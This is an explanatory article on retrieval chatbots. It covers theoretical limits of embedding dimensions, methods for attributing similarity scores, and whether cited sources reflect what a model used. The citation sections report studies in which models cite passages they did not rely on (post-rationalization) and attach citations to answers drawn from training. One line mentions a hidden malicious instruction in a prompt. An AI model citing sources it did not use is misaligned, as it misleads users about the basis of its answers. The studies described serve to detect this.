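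More dimensions make more sets possible. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many are necessary. Suppose a store holds n passages, every vector has length 1, and for *every* set of k passages there must be some question vector that returns it. They also require a margin γ: each passage in the set must score at least 2γ higher than each passage outside it. The number of dimensions d then has to satisfy

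d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k passages. The proof, from the paper's revised version, counts how many balls fit inside a larger ball:

1. Take two different sets, S and T, and the question vectors u_S and u_T that return them. Some passage i is in S but not in T, and some passage j is in T but not in S.
2. With u_S, passage i scores at least 2γ higher than j. With u_T, passage j scores at least 2γ higher than i. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ.
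3. The passage vectors have length 1, so vᵢ − vⱼ has a length of at most 2. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around all the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them. Each of the C(n, k) sets needs its own ball, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

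With a million passages, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, there are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ possible sets of 10 passages. The bound is then 52 dimensions, while OpenAI's smaller embedding model has 1,536. If a system passes on 20 passages, the bound rises only to 98. By this formula alone, an ordinary company chatbot has more than enough dimensions. The bound exceeds the 3,072 dimensions of OpenAI's larger model only when k reaches about 1,000, where it is 3,296.

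The formula gives only a lower bound, and the real requirement could be much higher. To test this, Weller and colleagues created a vector for each document and each question and adjusted the numbers directly, using the InfoNCE loss, until every pair of documents was retrieved for its own question. Embedding models are more constrained because they have to compute their vectors from text. The researchers added documents until the method failed. It worked for up to about 36 documents with 10 dimensions, 120 with 20, and 626 with 45. A hundred documents needed 19 dimensions, while the formula gives 4. A cubic curve fitted to these results puts the limit at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, but the second estimate extends the curve to nearly a hundred times the largest number of dimensions tested.

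### A simple task that embedding models fail

Weller and colleagues also built a plain-language test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Exactly two documents answer each question. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, in almost every possible pairing. A smaller version contains only those 46. The table gives the share of correct documents that appear among the top results, using each embedding model's full vectors.

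| Retriever | Numbers per vector | 50,000 documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 54.8% | 83.5% |
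| BM25 | none (keywords) | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The task is easy for a system that reads the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, received all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly. BM25 does well because the word in the question also appears in the document. When the researchers replaced the liked items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below the scores of most of the embedding models. Qwen3's fell by 38.9%.

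LIMIT shows that current embedding models can fail on very simple questions, but it is weak evidence that too few dimensions are the cause. In the experiment without language, 12 dimensions were enough for 46 documents, and the models in the table have at least 1,024. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this points to other weaknesses. They also trained a model on similar questions about other items, and its top ten results still included at most 2.8% of the correct documents. When they trained it on the test questions themselves, that figure rose to over 98%, even with 32 dimensions. The vectors could represent the right answers, but the model didn't learn from other examples how to place new ones. Dilution may be part of the reason, since dozens of unrelated likes from each document are combined in one vector and each question is about only one of them.

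### Does the number of dimensions matter in practice?

In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) ask the opposite question, which is why vectors of about a thousand numbers work so well for collections of millions or billions of documents. Part of the answer is that the number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the margin by which the right documents must outscore the rest. If any positive margin counts, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any k documents from a collection of any size, so five are enough for every possible pair. But for a million documents, their construction then guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which rounding the stored numbers would erase.

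They therefore ask how large the margin can be. Suppose every passage has its own axis, so that all the passage vectors are at right angles. The question vector for a set of k passages is their sum, scaled to length 1. It scores 1/√k with each passage in the set and 0 with the rest, and the margin is half that difference, 1/(2√k). Bangachev and colleagues show that the margin can't be much larger than this, even with unlimited dimensions. The largest margin is about 0.16 for k = 10 and 0.05 for k = 100. Some of Weller and colleagues' figures should therefore be read differently. For a million passages, k = 100 and a margin γ of 0.1, their formula gives a minimum of 425 dimensions, but no number of dimensions would be enough.

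Giving each passage its own axis would take a million dimensions for a million passages. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n, where n is the number of passages, gives nearly the same margin. With k fixed, going from a million passages to a billion raises the number of dimensions needed by only half. They also prove a lower bound that grows at nearly the same rate, so for large collections the number can't grow much more slowly.

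The theorem shows how fast the required number of dimensions grows, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of that number. With the constants in the proof, a search over a million documents with k = 10 and half the best margin would require roughly 50 million dimensions, which is more than one per document. Proofs of this kind tend to greatly overestimate the number needed, so the true figure is probably far lower.

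Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment without language, using a different loss. InfoNCE compares each correct document with the others, whereas the sigmoid loss scores each question-document pair separately. With the sigmoid loss, vectors with close to five dimensions could return every pair of documents, almost regardless of how many documents there were. The steep curve that Weller and colleagues found therefore reflects the training method at least as much as the geometry. Both teams adjusted the vectors directly, so nobody yet knows whether the sigmoid loss would help a retriever that has to read text.

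Weller and colleagues prove that a search using a fixed number of dimensions can't return every set of results with a given margin. Bangachev and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed grows slowly with the size of the collection. Both theorems are correct, and they don't conflict. When a chatbot passes on ten or twenty chunks, too few dimensions is an unlikely reason for a missing passage. The limit matters more for requests that combine conditions freely and have hundreds of correct results, such as "all contracts signed before 2020 or governed by French law", but even then Weller and colleagues can't predict which combinations will fail.

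### What a user can infer from a missing passage

When the chatbot's answer ignores the clause on fixed-term contracts, and the clause was in the store that the system searched, the employee can conclude only that enough other chunks ranked higher to exclude it. The system ranked them against its own query, which may differ from the employee's wording. The clause may still be at least as relevant as the chunks that ranked above it. The language model never received the clause, so it can't have considered and rejected it.

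A reply such as "the documents contain no rule on this" is some evidence that no rule exists, but its strength depends on how often the retriever misses existing rules. Suppose the company's retriever finds an existing rule 75% of the time, like the best of the six on Natural Questions, and never mistakes another passage for one. If the employee beforehand put the chance of a rule on fixed-term staff at 50%, a failed search should lower it to 20%. If the employee was 90% sure, perhaps because a colleague had mentioned the rule, it should fall only to 69%.

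The employee also can't tell from the answer why the clause was missing. The clause's length or wording, the agent's query, and the choice of retriever could each cause the same omission. If a second search for "fixed-term contracts section 7" finds the clause, the document was in the store and the first query failed to retrieve it. Searching again with a keyword tool is a better check than rephrasing the question for the same retriever, because different kinds of retriever tend to miss different passages. If neither search finds the clause, the remaining option is to read the contract terms directly.

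## Can a similarity score be broken down into reasons?

Unlike the employee, an engineer with access to the embedding model can try to split a score into parts. The handbook rule's 0.96 might come mostly from the word "leave", or mostly from "next year". Researchers have developed different methods that split a score into contributions from pairs of words, aspects of meaning chosen in advance, answers to yes/no questions, or directions in the space of vectors.

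### Why the credit goes to pairs

Researchers designed most attribution methods for models with a single input, such as a program that labels a film review as positive or negative. These methods give each word a share of the output. A similarity score comes from multiplying two inputs, so the same credit can be counted twice. Take the product 2 × 3 = 6. Setting the 2 to zero removes all 6, and so does setting the 3 to zero. If each number gets credit for the amount its removal takes away, the credit adds up to 12, twice the product. Similarly, "unused leave" in a question adds to the score only in combination with something in the passage. Opitz and colleagues therefore argue that similarity needs second-order methods, which give credit to pairs of features, one from each text.

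This is easy to do by hand for the leave example if the model is simple enough. Suppose a text's embedding is just the sum of vectors for its phrases. The question's (3, 4) is then the sum of (2, 1) for "unused leave", (0, 2) for "carry over" and (1, 1) for "next year". The handbook rule's (4, 3) is the sum of (0, 2) for "may carry", (1, −1) for "up to five days", (2, 1) for "annual leave" and (1, 1) for "into the next year". The other words add nothing. The dot product of two sums equals the sum of the dot products between their parts. Dividing each of these by 25, the product of the two embeddings' lengths, gives a table that adds up to the score:

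| | may carry | up to five days | annual leave | into the next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unused leave | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| carry over | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| next year | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| **Total** | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.28 | **0.96** |

The largest entry, 0.20, is for the pair "unused leave" and "annual leave". The phrase "up to five days" lowers the score slightly, even though it is the answer. Without it, the chunk's vector would be (3, 4), the same as the question's, and the cosine would be 1. These numbers are invented, and in the tests by Fayyaz and colleagues the answer usually raised the score. But the example shows that the most useful phrase in a passage may not have helped the system find that passage.

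The layers of a real embedding model mix information from all the words of a text before compressing it into one vector. The model doesn't add up phrase vectors, so an engineer can't simply write down a table like this one.

### Matching token by token

One solution is never to compress the text. ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token, computes its score as

s(x, y) = Σₜ maxᵤ (qₜ · cᵤ)

where qₜ is the vector of the question's t-th token and cᵤ the vector of the passage's u-th token. For each question token, the program finds the passage token with the largest dot product, and it adds up these best matches. If the invented phrase vectors are scaled to length 1, "unused leave" matches "annual leave", "carry over" matches "may carry", and "next year" matches "into the next year". Each match scores 1, so the total is 3, the maximum. "Up to five days" is nobody's best match and has no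 effect.

The model calculates the score from the list of best matches, so producing the list takes no extra computing. The formula is also asymmetric, which suits search because every part of the question should have a match in the passage, but most of a long passage doesn't need a match in the question. ColBERT-style models don't seem to lose accuracy by scoring this way, and one of them far outscored all the single-vector models on the LIMIT test. They need more storage, though, because a 100-word chunk takes at least 100 vectors instead of one.

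By the model's last layer, the vector for the token "leave" also carries information from the words around it, and those words may be what produced the match. Opitz and colleagues therefore warn that an alignment between token vectors can mislead people who read it as a match between the words on the page. If the retriever pairs "leave" in the question with "leave" in a chunk about sick pay, the display looks the same whether or not "sick" affected the vector.

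### Tracing a single vector back to the words

Most retrievers do compress each text into one vector. For these, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derived a way to compute a table of pairs that adds up to the score. A Siamese encoder is a network that embeds both texts with the same parameters. Their method, integrated Jacobians, works as follows:

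1. Choose a reference text r with no content, such as a row of filler tokens, and subtract its embedding from every other embedding. The reference then has the embedding 0.
2. Move from the reference to the question a in small steps along a straight line. At each step, compute how sensitive every number in the embedding is to every number in the input. This table of sensitivities is the Jacobian. Its average over the whole line is Jₐ.
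3. The average sensitivity times the total change in the input gives the total change in the embedding, just as average speed times time gives distance. So e(a) = Jₐ(a − r).
4. Do the same for the passage b, with a reference r′ of the same length as b, and insert both results into the dot product:

e(a) · e(b) = (a − r)ᵀ JₐᵀJ_b (b − r′) = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Each Aᵢⱼ is the contribution of one input number from the question and one from the passage. Adding up the entries that belong to the same two tokens gives a table like the one for the leave question. The sum is slightly off because a computer can take only a finite number of steps, but anyone can check the size of the error. In one example, which compared two opinions of some coffee, the score was 0.82 and the error after 500 steps was about 0.001. The table linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee".

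However, the credit in that table went to token vectors in the network's ninth layer rather than to the words themselves. Those vectors already contain context, so part of ColBERT's problem remains. For the layers closest to the input, this model's error had not begun to shrink after 2,500 steps. In a RoBERTa-based model of the same depth, the error at the input itself was down to about 0.01.

Making the sum exact also lowers accuracy somewhat, because engineers have to retrain the model with shifted embeddings and a dot product in place of the cosine. Möller and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between model scores and human ratings of sentence pairs, multiplied by 100. Their best model fell from 87.6 to 85.9, a drop they call modest. Both figures use the cosine, but the table adds up to the dot product, and with that the retrained model reached only 82.6. They did not test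 search tasks. An approximate version from 2024 works on unmodified models, and according to Opitz and colleagues, its results agree reasonably well with the exact ones.

The few largest entries are often not enough to explain a score. On average, the top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so for many sentence pairs their total was far from the actual score. Negative entries elsewhere in the table can cancel large positive ones. To bring the standard deviation below 5%, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the token pairs. A question of ten tokens and a chunk of thirty have 300 pairs, so a dependable explanation would have to list about 234 of them.

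### Passing relevance backwards

BiLRP produces the same kind of table in a different way. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced it as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. That method starts with a network's output and passes it back one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 0.6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 0.4 and 0.2.

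For a similarity score, the program does this for each number in both embeddings. It then multiplies every result for the question by every result for the passage and adds up the products. In the leave example, "unused leave" and "annual leave" each contribute 2 to the first number of their text's embedding and 1 to the second. The pair gets 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and dividing by 25 gives the 0.20 in the table.

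Checking such a table requires a case where the right answer is known. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, created one by training a model to count the nouns that two sentences have in common. The correct table then has entries only where the same noun appears in both. BiLRP's tables had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones. Comparing the token vectors directly scored lower, at 0.67, because it also highlighted shared words that weren't nouns. The test assumes that the model really counted nouns, but its counts on new sentences had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ones, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from the model rather than BiLRP.

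When applied to ordinary models, the method found some odd reasons for similarity scores. In a version of BERT that averages its token vectors, the largest positive contribution across 1,379 sentence pairs came from matching the markers that end each text. This model's scores agreed poorly with human ratings. A model trained for sentence similarity relied much less on that match and more on noun-noun and noun-verb pairs. In biomedical texts, it gave high scores mainly by matching identical or nearly identical words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia". Vasileiou and Eberle point out that this works for sentences that really are similar, but not for distinguishing sentences that share words and differ in meaning.

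An engineer can use such findings to reject a model, but they are less useful to the employee, who would learn nothing about leave from knowing that both texts have an end.

BiLRP is also slow. It needs one backward pass through the network for each number in each embedding. With 768 numbers per embedding, one sentence pair took about two minutes on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. With OpenAI's smaller model, a pair would need 3,072 passes. Both BiLRP and integrated Jacobians also require access to the network itself, and a company that buys embeddings from OpenAI receives only the finished vectors.

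### Why an exact sum is not enough

Möller and colleagues argue that their attributions are provably correct and explain the score faithfully because the values in the table add up to the score. But dividing 0.96 equally among all the pairs would also add up exactly. Integrated Jacobians are much better than that because they follow the model's own computation, but they still depend on which reference text is chosen and which path is taken from it.

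Suppose one number in an embedding is the product of two inputs, "not" and "good", each of which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Raising both inputs from 0 to 1 at the same rate gives each word half the credit. Raising "not" first and "good" afterwards gives all the credit to "good", because the product stays at 0 until "good" begins to rise. In both cases the credit adds up to 1. Raising them at the same rate is a sensible convention because it treats the words equally, but nothing in the model determines which method to use.

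Lucas Möller later took a more cautious view in a 2025 survey he co-wrote with Opitz and others. They write that no method can guarantee faithfulness and that none of these explanations should be read as the only true one. They suggest treating each method as a separate piece of evidence. For example, several kinds of test indicate that similarity models take too little account of negation, and their combined results are more convincing than any single table.

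### Building the reasons into the model

Engineers can train an embedding whose parts have known meanings, instead of explaining a finished one. S3BERT, which Juri Opitz and Anette Frank introduced in 2022, splits the embedding into sections for aspects such as negation, quantity and who did what to whom. A program turns each sentence into a graph of its meaning and scores how similar the graphs of two sentences are in each aspect. Training adjusts each section so that its similarity across the two sentences matches the score for its aspect, while another term in the loss keeps the overall similarity score close to the original model's.

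S3BERT gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score, and the different quantities lower it. This breakdown is closer to an ordinary reason than a table of tokens is, and it could show that a chunk about five days differs in quantity from one about ten. But someone has to choose the aspects and supply a way to measure them. Whatever they miss goes into a leftover section, and that section's share of the score is unlabeled. The aspects also don't include whether a chunk is still in force or applies to this employee.

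Yes/no questions allow a wider choice of features. In a 2024 method that Opitz and colleagues describe, Vinamra Benara and colleagues had a language model answer questions about a text, such as whether it is about sports, and used the answers as the embedding. Yiqun Sun and colleagues generated the questions automatically. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arranged them in levels from general to specific:

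1. A program sorts about 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters and splits these repeatedly, down to 4,996 small ones.
2. For each cluster, GPT-4o mini writes ten questions whose answer should be yes for texts inside the cluster and no for texts outside it. After the program removes near-duplicates, the most specific level has 13,914 questions.
3. A small network for each question learns to predict the answer. A text's embedding is the resulting list of ones and zeros.
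4. To explain a match, the program collects the questions answered yes for both texts and replaces each with a related, more general question. Several specific questions often share the same general one, so the list gets shorter.

The table compares these embeddings with others. Similarity is the correlation with human ratings, times 100. Retrieval is a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

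| Method | Similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings | 82.3 | 58.0 |
| BM25 (keywords) | not given | 43.2 |
| Hierarchical, 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 31.6 |
| Sun's method, 16,419 questions | 79.3 | 30.9 |
| Hierarchical, 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 27.3 |
| Hierarchical, 861 questions | 74.3 | 16.7 |
| A version of Benara's method | 65.2 | 17.2 |

The best question-based embeddings are nearly as good as OpenAI's at rating sentence pairs but far worse at search, which is what a chatbot needs. They are also worse at search than BM25, a formula from the 1990s whose score can already be explained because it is a sum over the words that the query and the document share. A company that wants searches it can explain would do better with BM25, as long as its staff use the same words as its documents.

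The yes/no answers are less transparent than they look. The small networks predict them from an ordinary embedding of the text, produced by another model, rather than from the text itself. A reader can see that the answer to "Is this about health?" was yes, but still cannot see why.

A list of what two texts share also leaves out what only one of them contains, and people search to find information that their question lacks. An example that Oda and colleagues present as a success shows this problem. The query asks at what level blood pressure is too low, and the passage mentions that many healthy people have readings of 90/60. The system answered yes for both texts to questions about health, education and explaining a concept. It answered no for the query and yes for the passage to "Is there mention of commonly accepted blood pressure thresholds?" This question therefore counts as a difference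 rather than a shared feature, even though the threshold is the main reason the passage answers the query.

### Looking for meaning in finished vectors

For vectors of length 1, the cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, but the dimensions have no particular meaning. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses a statistical method called independent component analysis (ICA) to look for more meaningful axes. ICA first whitens the vectors, so that their variance is equal in all directions, and then rotates the axes until the values along them are as independent of each other as possible. People name each axis by looking at the words with the highest values on it.

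In word vectors of 300 numbers, "ultraviolet" and "light" had a cosine similarity of 0.485. An axis that the researchers named "spectrum" contributed 0.296 of this, and the next largest, "chemistry", contributed only 0.030, which makes the explanation short and readable. The researchers also applied independent component analysis (ICA) separately to four language models and found more than 100 axes whose content matched across these models and the word vectors. This suggests that the axes are not specific to one model.

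But the same score can be broken down along different axes. Scaled to length 1, the vectors for the leave question and the handbook rule are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so each dimension contributes 0.48 to the cosine of 0.96. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the vectors become about (0.99, 0.14) and (0.99, −0.14), and the contributions become 0.98 and −0.02. The cosine is still 0.96, but instead of two equal reasons there is now one, and the other dimension slightly lowers the score. Researchers prefer the ICA axes because people can interpret them, but the retriever doesn't use them when it ranks chunks.

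Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Whitening changes the vectors, so the cosine they explain differs from the original model's. Some axes have no clear meaning. Their main experiments concern single words and tokens, and even these can give surprising results. For example, one of the strongest axes for "light" is "boxing", presumably because of the weight classes. A chunk of several hundred words may not divide as neatly.

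A *sparse autoencoder*, which has a similar purpose, is a network that learns many directions and approximates each embedding as a combination of a few of them. People or language models can then try to name the directions. Oda and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Wonseok Shin and Songkuk Kim that uses this technique to align sentence embeddings with human concepts. There are usually more directions than the embedding has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. If the question's vector contains 2 of direction f and the chunk's contains 3 of direction g, the pair adds 6(f · g) to the dot product, even though the texts share neither feature. The explanation must again cover pairs of directions, and also any part of the vectors the network failed to reconstruct.

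### Which words matched, and why that should count

The evaluations of these methods mostly measure numerical properties. Möller and colleagues checked whether the table added up to the score. Vasileiou and Eberle compared their table with known matches and tested which words affected the embedding most. Oda and colleagues estimated the burden on readers by counting questions, and they acknowledge that people still need to evaluate the method more fully. No users in these experiments saw an explanation and then decided whether to rely on a search result, so the results don't show whether an employee with such a table would notice more errors than one without it.

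Even a perfect table would answer only part of the employee's question. Möller and colleagues write that their attributions can show which pairs of features are relevant to a score "but not why". The table for the handbook rule has 0.20 for "unused leave" and "annual leave". If the employee asks why that match should count in the rule's favour, the engineer can only say that texts with such phrases often formed pairs in the training data, which explains how the number came about but gives no reason to think that the rule settles the employee's case.

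Splitting the fixed-term contracts clause's score of 0.60 in the same way gives 0.40 for "unused leave", 0 for "carry over" and 0.20 for "next year". The engineer can now explain that the clause ranked below the newsletter because nothing in it matched "carry over". Someone in the personnel department would find this explanation irrelevant. To them, the clause matters because it excludes some staff from section 7. The retriever scored each chunk only against the question, so no breakdown of the 0.60 can show how one chunk affects another.

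## Does the source a chatbot cites explain its answer?

A table of word pairs is of little use to the employee, but many chatbots provide something more familiar, a source for each claim. The answer "You can carry over up to five days" might link to section 7 of the handbook. The employee can check the claim against that section. The link also suggests that the model took the figure from there, which may not be true.

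*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It calls a correct citation *faithful* if the model received the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

By this definition only a correct citation can be faithful, which leaves out sources that cause errors. If the model misreads the handbook and writes "fifteen days", the handbook contributed to the error, but a link to it is neither correct nor faithful. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to make it. An engineer who wants to know where "fifteen" came from needs contributive attribution.

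### Answering first and citing afterwards

Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for documents that match it. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations cannot reflect how the model reached its answer. Many chatbots instead generate citation markers along with the answer, producing each marker the same way as any other token.

The model can still take "five days" from its training instead of the handbook. Once it has written "up to five days", it is very likely to add the marker for the passage that contains those words. The answer and the link look exactly as they would if the model had relied on the handbook. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*.

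van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the computation behind the marker in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They ran the same question twice, for example "What is the capital of Uganda?" In one run the model received a document with the answer, and in the other an irrelevant document with the same sentence structure. It cited the relevant document and not the irrelevant one. The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference shifted between starting a citation and ending the sentence.

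Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question was identical in both. Those values seem to record that the document mentions the same country. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that affected the citation most. When the researchers amplified the components involved by 20%, the model produced over 90% of the citations it had left out, and its answers barely changed.

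So the decision to cite can vary while the answer stays the same, which suggests that the two are partly separate. But this doesn't show that the answers came from training, since the model may use the document both to answer and to decide whether to cite it. The main experiments also used very short documents, and the prompt told the model to cite a document only if it was relevant, so checking whether the document mentions Uganda is a sensible shortcut for that task.

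### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. Each prompt included a question from Natural Questions and five passages.

1. The model answers a question and cites its sources.
2. The researchers take a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
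3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

Two words without context cannot support a claim, so a model that cites them is probably matching words. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was chosen at random (116 of the 936 in which the phrase reappeared). The rate was 57% for passages it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

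The experiment measured the share of planted phrases that received a citation, which was up to 57%. That doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. In the original run, the model may well have used the passage it cited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a missing control, which measures how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words. The model almost never cites a retrieved passage that it had originally left uncited, because removing the words restores the original prompt. For a passage that it had already cited for another sentence, the rate depends on how citations are counted. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100%, so the 79% to 90% they measured with planted words is an artefact.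 Wallat and colleagues write that they looked for citations of the planted phrase itself, so this objection may not apply to their 55%, but they ran no control to check this.

With uncited passages, Khan and Bhuyan found that the citation followed the planted words in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web text. They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. All the models worked from fixed passages, so the agents might behave differently when they run their own searches.

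In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the citation moved to the cartoon. They acknowledge that it may have moved because the altered passage did contain those words and the prompt had told the model to answer from the passages. The summary also mentioned the Joker, so with the added words it weakly supported the claim.

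### Changing the fact in the passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test the answer instead of the citation. They choose a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. A model that reports the false number must have taken it from the passages, while one that repeats the original number has answered from training.

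When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. For the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, it gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages, although the researchers had removed that year from all three.

In six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the researchers could classify came from training. Within the Qwen family, the share rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. The four largest models attached a citation to at least 89% of the claims from training, about as often as to claims taken from the passages.

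These figures suggest that small models mostly follow the passages, but the rates depend on how implausible the false number is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting a date two centuries off is reasonable, so the test partly measures resistance to absurd evidence. About a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers gave the false number but included an objection to the source. One answer, for example, gave 2029 as the year the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired, and added that the date might be an error.

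The usual automatic check on citations is a second model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues found that this check was no better than chance at identifying claims that came from training. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with what it wrote. This is a good argument about ordinary use, where the handbook supports "five days" whether or not the model relied on it. But it doesn't explain their own result, because the edited passages contradicted the claims from training. The checkers failed to detect a wrong number, which is a different and more worrying fault.

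### Removing passages

A more general way to test whether the model used a source is to remove it and see how much less probable the answer becomes. With many sources, testing every combination would take too long. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, estimates the effects from a small number of random removals:

1. A program divides the text in the prompt into d sources, usually sentences. It keeps each one with a probability of ½ and records the choice as a list v of ones (kept) and zeros (removed).
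2. The model computes the probability f(v) of the original answer, given only the sources that remain.
3. The program converts this probability to log-odds, y = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))], because a straight-line formula can produce values outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. After n such removals, the program fits a linear formula to the results:

ŷ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |w_d|. The penalty makes most weights exactly 0. Each remaining weight is the estimated effect of one source on the answer's log-odds.

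Most statements depend on only a few sources, so a small number of removals is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 removals in one example with 98 sentences. On three datasets, ContextCite identified influential sources at least as well as the alternatives they tried, including attention weights and the cosine similarity between each source and the answer. When they hid a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

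ContextCite's developers acknowledge that it may fail when several sources contain the same information. Suppose the leave chatbot receives the handbook rule, an intranet page that repeats it, and the newsletter that mentions ten days. The table gives invented probabilities for the answer "five". It uses base-2 logarithms to keep the numbers whole.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "five" | Odds | Log-odds |
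|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.89 | 8 to 1 | 3 |
| Handbook and newsletter | 0.89 | 8 to 1 | 3 |
| Intranet page and newsletter | 0.89 | 8 to 1 | 3 |
| Handbook and intranet page | 0.94 | 16 to 1 | 4 |
| Handbook only | 0.94 | 16 to 1 | 4 |
| Intranet page only | 0.94 | 16 to 1 | 4 |
| Newsletter only | 0.11 | 1 to 8 | −3 |
| None | 0.20 | 1 to 4 | −2 |

Removing the handbook and the intranet page, which both contain the rule, lowers the probability of "five" from 0.89 to 0.11. Removing either one alone changes nothing, and removing only the newsletter makes "five" more probable. An engineer who removes one passage at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the rule.

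A linear formula fitted to all eight rows does better. Each passage's weight is the average log-odds of the rows that include it minus the average of the rows that don't. For the handbook this is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. The intranet page also gets 3 and the newsletter gets −1, though the LASSO penalty would shrink all three weights a little. The formula correctly predicts that removing both copies lowers the log-odds by 6, but it also predicts that removing one copy lowers them by 3, when nothing changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few removals to test the formula's predictions, which would expose this error.

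Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit, average what each passage contributes over every possible order of adding the passages. In this example, whichever copy is added first contributes 6 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 3 again. With 20 passages, an exact calculation requires over a million combinations. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids repeated removals by using a language model to score the sources, so its results depend on that model's judgement. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which also uses Shapley values, notes that passages retrieved for the same question often overlap.

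None of these methods can show which copy the model used. If the model relied on the handbook and switched to the intranet page only when the handbook was missing, the table would be the same. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which passage the model read from two questions that removal does test. Removing one passage tests whether the answer needs that passage, and removing every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact.

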